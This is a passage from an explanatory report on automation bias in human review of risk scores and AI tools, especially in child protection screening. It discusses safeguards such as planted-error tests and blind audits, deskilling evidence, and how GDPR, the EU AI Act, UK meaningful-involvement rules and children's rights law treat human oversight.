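An agency could use practice cases with planted errors for training as well as for testing, but their value as training is uncertain. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less afterwards, but they warn that this can also make people too reluctant to follow it. In *Bias in the Loop*, starting with three wrong figures made no clear difference.

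Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how often people miss mistakes. If a screener catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%. That range is too wide to rank colleagues, but it can show that a team misses many errors. The Greek experiment with wrong marks shows that researchers can safely run such tests in education.

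Practice cases don't show what happens in real ones, so an agency also needs to audit both agreements and overrides. Suppose a team agrees with the tool on 920 of 1,000 referrals and overrides it on 80. Experienced colleagues re-examine 50 decisions of each kind without seeing the tool's score, and judge that five of the agreements and 15 of the overrides were wrong. The error rate is three times as high for overrides, but across all 1,000 referrals that works out to about 92 wrong agreements and 24 wrong overrides. A manager who audited only overrides would miss most of the errors and would probably discourage staff from disagreeing with the tool. None of the studies described here tested whether such audits change behaviour.

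### Time, caseload and unaided practice

All of these safeguards depend on the worker having time to use them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. A screener with a seven-hour day and 12 referrals has 35 minutes for each. If the call and notes take 20 minutes, she has 15 left to read the file. If her manager raises her load to 18 referrals because the tool saves time, she has about three minutes left for each file.

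More time helps only if workers have a way to check the tool's output. Rosbach and colleagues note that automation bias also occurs when people have just one task, possibly because the output is hard to verify. No study described here randomly varied caseloads, so the effect of smaller caseloads on over-reliance is unknown. Supervision is also untested, although a supervisor could easily ask for the worker's view of a family before either of them mentions the score.

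People who always work with a tool may also lose the skill to judge without it. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on a screen. Sánchez describes a Polish study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. But the study compared only two periods, so other changes could explain the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no clear loss of skill after doctors used AI. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after its use. The less experienced doctors found at least one sizeable growth in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. For experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither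 group's rate after using AI was clearly different from its rate before. However, some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and doctors who use AI for years might still lose skill.

Workers may also learn a tool's mistakes and repeat them without it. When Vicente and Matute switched off the AI in their third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still made errors on 24% of the samples it had always got wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. A screener who has worked for years with a tool that gives too much weight to old referrals might start to give them too much weight herself.

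Regular practice without the tool could protect against both problems, although nobody has shown that it does. Some families would lose whatever benefit the score brings. An agency could limit this loss by hiding the score in only a small share of cases.

### Leaving the tool out

In the third tissue experiment, the best safeguard would have been to turn the AI off. People without it made errors on about 3% of all the samples, while the warned group made errors on about 6%, even though the AI was right about five-sixths of them. The task was so easy that good advice could hardly improve on unaided judgement, but bad advice did a lot of damage.

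An agency has good reason not to use a tool when its staff already judge well without it, or when nobody can check the output before it causes serious harm. Weak evidence of benefit should weigh more heavily against a tool when the people affected can't easily complain. An agency can also use a tool for only part of the work, for example to transcribe visits but not to write assessments.

If the Colorado result is right, a county that refused to use a score for fear of automation bias would miss out on a reduction in harm. But an agency should be slow to introduce a tool for decisions that are hard to undo if it can't compare its staff's decisions with and without the tool and can't point to a good comparison from similar work elsewhere.

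### A design for one screening team

Suppose Leah's council has six screeners who each handle ten referrals a day, and it has good evidence that its risk score is useful. A screener takes the call, reads the file and records a decision before seeing the score and the main facts behind it. If the score conflicts with that decision, a colleague reads the file without seeing the score or the first decision, and then the two discuss the case.

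| Part of the design | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The screener decides before seeing the score | Tests outside child protection, with mixed results |
| The screen describes what the tool found and links to the records, with no recommendation | Partly on tests of flags and easily checked explanations |
| The screen states how often the tool is wrong | Tests on students and online participants, with mixed results |
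| Software warns when the score and the file use different data | Reasoning from the Allegheny fault |
| A colleague reads the file when the score and the decision conflict | Reasoning |
| The screener links to one entry in the file, whether she agrees or overrides | Reasoning, partly from the pilots' false memories |
| A manager arranges a blind audit of 25 agreements and 25 overrides each month | Reasoning |
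| Each screener does 20 practice cases with planted errors every three months | Reasoning, with mixed evidence on training |
| The software hides the score for a random tenth of families | Reasoning about skill, with a comparison like Colorado's |
| The council doesn't raise the daily number of referrals | Research on mental load, but no test of caseloads |

The team receives 60 referrals a day. Recording a first decision takes two minutes per referral, or two hours a day. If the score conflicts with the first decision in 12 cases and each second reading takes 15 minutes, that adds three hours. With the audits and practice cases, the design requires nearly one more full-time screener.

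Hiding the score for a tenth of families would also let the council test whether the score helps. In a year of 250 working days, about 1,500 referrals would have no score and 13,500 would have one. If the council could link these referrals to hospital records, and few families came back more than once, a year's data would give a comparison about as precise as the Colorado trial's.

A council that couldn't afford all this should keep the missing-data warning and the audit. The warning takes almost no staff time, and the audit, at about 12 hours a month, would show whether the team has a problem that justifies paying for the rest.

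## What does the law require of the human decision maker?

Few of these safeguards are compulsory anywhere. Most of the law applies the simpler test of whether a person took a real part in the decision. European data protection law imposes extra duties when a machine makes a significant decision alone, but usually not when a person decides with a machine's help.

### When a person's involvement counts

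Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if a contract makes the decision necessary, or if a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards.

A recital (a passage that explains a law but is not binding) adds that such a decision "should not concern a child". In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities interpreted this wording less strictly than a ban. They accepted that an organisation may sometimes need to make automated decisions about children, for example to protect a child's welfare. The recital may therefore protect children least in services that decide whether they are safe.

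An agency can't avoid Article 22 by having someone click "accept". Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the UK regulator's early view that rubber-stamping does not count as human input, and that automation bias is a particular risk with complex AI systems. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

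### When the score is the decision

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to organisations that only produce scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the applicant's data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got a proper explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

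A court cannot tell how heavily an agency relies on a risk score just from how often its decisions match the score. Suppose a child protection agency in an EU country buys risk scores from a company and closes 98% of the referrals that score low. This resembles SCHUFA's case, where the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. But if screeners would have closed 96% of the same referrals without the score, they are hardly drawing on it. To apply the ruling properly, a court would need the kind of comparison that researchers made in Colorado, and few agencies could supply one.

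The American tools would probably be weaker cases, because Allegheny's supervisors departed from the mandatory label in at least a fifth of cases and the score in the western county barely changed decisions. The ruling also concerned a bank loan, so a lawyer would have to argue by analogy. An agency that calculates its own scores has no outside supplier, but after this ruling it would struggle to argue that a score becomes the screener's own decision when she clicks.

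An agency whose staff approved every output without thinking could still comply with Article 22 if a national law authorised the automated decision and included safeguards. But the agency would have to treat the decision as automated and could not count its staff's approval as a safeguard.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties, by contrast, apply even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. The supplier must also enable the reviewer to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and apparently the first that any EU law has named.

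Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Public bodies must also assess the effect of some systems on fundamental rights before using them. A council that builds its own tool can also count as the supplier, and then has the supplier's duties as well. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared 37 UK and EU documents on the use of AI in public services and found that they leave important choices about testing and review to the organisations using it.

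*Automation Bias in the AI Act* objects to this division of duties because the supplier must make reviewers aware of the bias, while many of its causes lie in the organisation that uses the system. A supplier can put a warning in its manual, but it can't reduce a screener's caseload or cancel a monthly meeting about her overrides.

Staff could approve every output without the agency breaching either article. The supplier would provide a warning and a way to override the system, and the agency would appoint trained people with the authority to override it, but neither article sets a minimum rate of disagreement. Making people aware of a problem may not achieve much, since the AI in the European Commission's hiring experiment still influenced professionals who had been warned about discrimination.

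The Act has one stricter rule for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by matching a face on a street camera to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check helps less if both people tend to make the same mistakes, as they probably do when comparing the same two faces. EU or national law can waive the rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Estimating age does not identify anyone, so the rule would not cover software like the Home Office's even if the UK were still in the EU.

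### Is child protection high-risk?

The Act lists the high-risk uses in an annex, which names education, asylum and law enforcement but not child protection.

| Use | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Deciding school admissions, marking pupils' work, detecting cheating in tests | Yes |
| Helping police assess whether a young person will reoffend | Yes, and illegal if based only on profiling or personality |
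| Helping officials examine an asylum claim | Yes, which probably includes estimating age for that purpose |
| Deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and services | Yes |
| Predicting which pupils will drop out | Unclear |
| Scoring child protection referrals | Unclear |
| Transcribing a home visit | Probably not |

The annex covers systems that evaluate whether someone is eligible for an essential public service. The best argument for including referral scores is that child protection is such a service, but a family under investigation has not applied for anything. A tool used to offer families voluntary help would fit the wording better than one used to send an investigator, although a mistaken investigation can do more damage. Courts have not had to settle the point because these duties do not apply yet.

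A system on the list can be exempt from the duties if it only does preparatory work or otherwise has no material influence on the decision. A system that profiles individuals is never exempt, so a risk score could not qualify. A note-taking tool might be exempt, even though its drafts can influence an assessment more than its supplier realises.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A system already in use by then is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. The 2030 date applies only to systems already in use, although Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* presents it as the deadline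 for all public authority systems. A school authority that starts using a new high-risk tool in 2028 would therefore have to comply at once, while one that bought the same kind of tool in 2026 could have until 2030, when a nine-year-old assessed by the tool in late 2026 would be about 13.

The same amendments weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

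### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant automated decisions, provided that people can learn about them, respond, contest them and get a human to intervene. The regulator, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026.

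They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, which became the Information Commission in September 2026, has explained how it interprets this. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the person should:

- review the decision at a point where she can still change it
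- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits
- take account of the relevant data.

The decision maker should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The organisation should also keep a record of what she did.

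Allegheny's arrangements might not pass this test if a British council copied them. Staff there had the authority to disagree with the score, but the county had deliberately told them little about how it worked.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a recruitment case study that is easy to apply to Leah. A manager sees each candidate's score as red, amber or green. She has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated. Many employers had told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise.

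If Leah's screener reads the files of high-scoring families but closes low-scoring referrals after only a glance, the closures would be automated decisions but the investigations would not. This result is useful because omission errors occur in closures, and families are least likely to complain about a closure. It would also create a serious legal problem for the council, because child protection files often contain health data, and the law allows automated decisions based on such data only under narrow conditions. The council would probably need to show that a law authorised the decision and that a substantial public interest justified using the data.

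The test works less well for the strong form of automation bias, in which a screener looks at the evidence and defers to the score anyway. She has reviewed the case, considered the data and had authority to act, so a regulator who checked the five criteria one by one might well find her involvement meaningful.

A council could also pass even if its staff approved every output, provided they had really examined each case. With a very accurate tool, that might be the right result. To tell such a council from one where staff approve outputs without examining the cases, the regulator would need more evidence than a ticked "reviewed" box, such as computer logs.

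The rules on automated decisions make no special provision for children. But according to the ICO's *What if we want to profile children or make automated decisions*, organisations should avoid making automated decisions about children where possible, and must assess the risks first if they plan to make them. One of its examples is a council that uses software to decide who gets free school meals.

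Police and other law enforcement bodies follow a separate version of the rule on automated decisions, in the part of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Under that version, a decision is significant only if it affects the person adversely. If software wrongly rated a teenager as low risk and the police released him without review, the rule might not apply, even if he or someone else then came to harm.

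The ICO's interpretation is still provisional. Consultation on its draft guidance on automated decisions closed in May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) still lists the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code must cover children's data, courts will have to take it into account, and it is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

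### The duty to keep an open mind

Two older British rules apply whether or not a decision counts as automated. When Parliament gives an official a power to decide, she may not hand that power to someone else without permission, or "fetter" her discretion by following a policy so rigidly that she ignores the case before her. She can have a policy, as long as she is willing to listen to reasons for departing from it. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, argue that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches these rules.

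This rule can cover the strong form of automation bias that the data protection test may miss. The Allegheny screener who said "I have to recommend it" did not have to follow the score. In England, a family's lawyer could use a remark like that as evidence that an official had wrongly treated a score as binding. The lawyer would have a much weaker case if the official had said "The score persuaded me", because officials may be persuaded by advice.

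The official must also apply the legal test as it is worded. Under the Children Act 1989, an English council must make enquiries if it has "reasonable cause to suspect" that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. A score that predicts removal from home does not measure this, so if Leah's screener closes the referral only because the score is low, she has not applied the test.

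An agency whose staff always agreed with the tool would not automatically break this rule either, because they might have considered every case properly. A family would have to prove otherwise, usually through judicial review, which is expensive and has a short time limit. Zerilli and colleagues found little sign that courts or governments in the six other countries they studied had treated automation bias as a major problem of fair procedure.

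Their practical advice also conflicts somewhat with the legal rule. They recommend preventing people from interfering with a machine's output on tasks the machine does much better than they do. That is sensible for counting earlier referrals, but an agency that applied it to the decision whether to investigate would remove the discretion the law requires the official to keep.

### English policy and two American rules

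England relies mostly on these general laws, along with the government's new AI guidance for social care. In *Predictive AI in children's social care*, a response to the Department for Education's call for evidence, the family law barrister Bath (2026) argues that legislators should add stronger legal and procedural safeguards because predictive tools could do "significant and often irreversible damage". This argument is strongest for scores that affect whether a council opens an investigation or removes a child. For note-taking tools, a required standard of checking might be enough.

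The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, although the federal government is paying states to try predictive tools. Courts and legislatures have made narrower rules. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, but not to let a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The report given to the judge must include a warning about the tool's limits, including that it describes groups and not individuals. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

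The last requirement demands more of the judge than a warning does, because she has to find reasons that would support the sentence without the score. But a judge who had already chosen a sentence because of the score could usually find such reasons, for example the seriousness of the offence, so she could follow every score and still write an explanation that an appeal court would accept.

New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use for decisions that affect the public. The reports help journalists and researchers find out that a tool exists, but they don't tell a mother whether the child welfare agency's tool flagged her. The law also doesn't require staff to review anything, so an agency could comply even if its staff approved every output.

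### What children's rights add

Human involvement in a decision does not by itself satisfy the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 3 makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them, and requires adults to give those views due weight according to her age and maturity.

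A best-interests decision must be about the particular child. In a 2013 comment on Article 3, the UN committee that monitors the convention called for an individual assessment, with reasons that show how the decision maker weighed the child's interests. "The score was 4" could not meet that standard, because the score is based on what happened to other children with similar records. The right to be heard is even harder to satisfy by approving a tool's output, because someone has to speak to Leah or to a person who represents her.

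An agency could still listen to a child and then simply follow the score. The right to be heard is also weaker in practice at the first stage, where a screener may have 15 minutes and no way to reach the child. If she closes the referral, nobody may ever ask for the child's views. A teenager whom border officers wrongly treat as an adult can also lose these protections.

The convention's legal force depends on the country. The United States has never ratified it. The UK has, but families in England generally can't sue under it directly. In 2024, Scotland made it part of domestic law for many of the things its public bodies do. English law contains a version of the right to be heard. When a council investigates possible harm to a child, the Children Act requires it to find out the child's wishes and feelings, as far as is practicable and consistent with her welfare, and to consider them before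 deciding what to do.

### Can the law forbid a bias?

A court can check whether a screener had the file, fifteen minutes to read it, proper training and the authority to disagree. To establish automation bias, it would have to find that she would have decided differently if she had given the evidence its proper weight. That is nearly impossible for a single referral, especially if good social workers would disagree about the right answer. There is therefore a good case for laws that require such conditions instead of forbidding the bias.

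Those conditions do not guarantee that people exercise judgement. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and were told to check them, but still followed most of the wrong instructions. Legal conditions can also become a formality. One common approach is to send only uncertain outputs to a human. Yorke tested it by having GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic under eight different set-ups. Accuracy was between 68% and 70% in all eight, but the same confidence threshold sent 41% of the outputs for review under one set-up and 0.9% under another. The way Yorke extracted the confidence scores may explain part of that gap. Still, an agency could truthfully report that people review all uncertain cases even if they see very few of the system's outputs.

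European and British data protection law also gives agencies a reason to exaggerate the human's role. An agency must give a family special rights to contest an automated decision only if the screener's involvement was not meaningful, so it benefits from calling its tool "decision support", as the employers in the ICO's study did. The AI Act largely avoids this problem because its duties still apply when a person signs off on the decision. For most high-risk uses, it will also let people seriously affected by a decision ask for an explanation of the AI system's role. But each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a council that ignores these duties may face a smaller fine than a company would, or none.

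The law could instead regulate the bias across many cases, where it can be measured. For example, it could require an agency to test its reviewers with planted errors and publish how many they caught. Agencies might choose easy errors to improve their figures, so an outside body would have to set the tests. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* proposes a more modest step, that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias. Standards are easier to update than statutes, and the delay to December 2027 leaves time to add these references.
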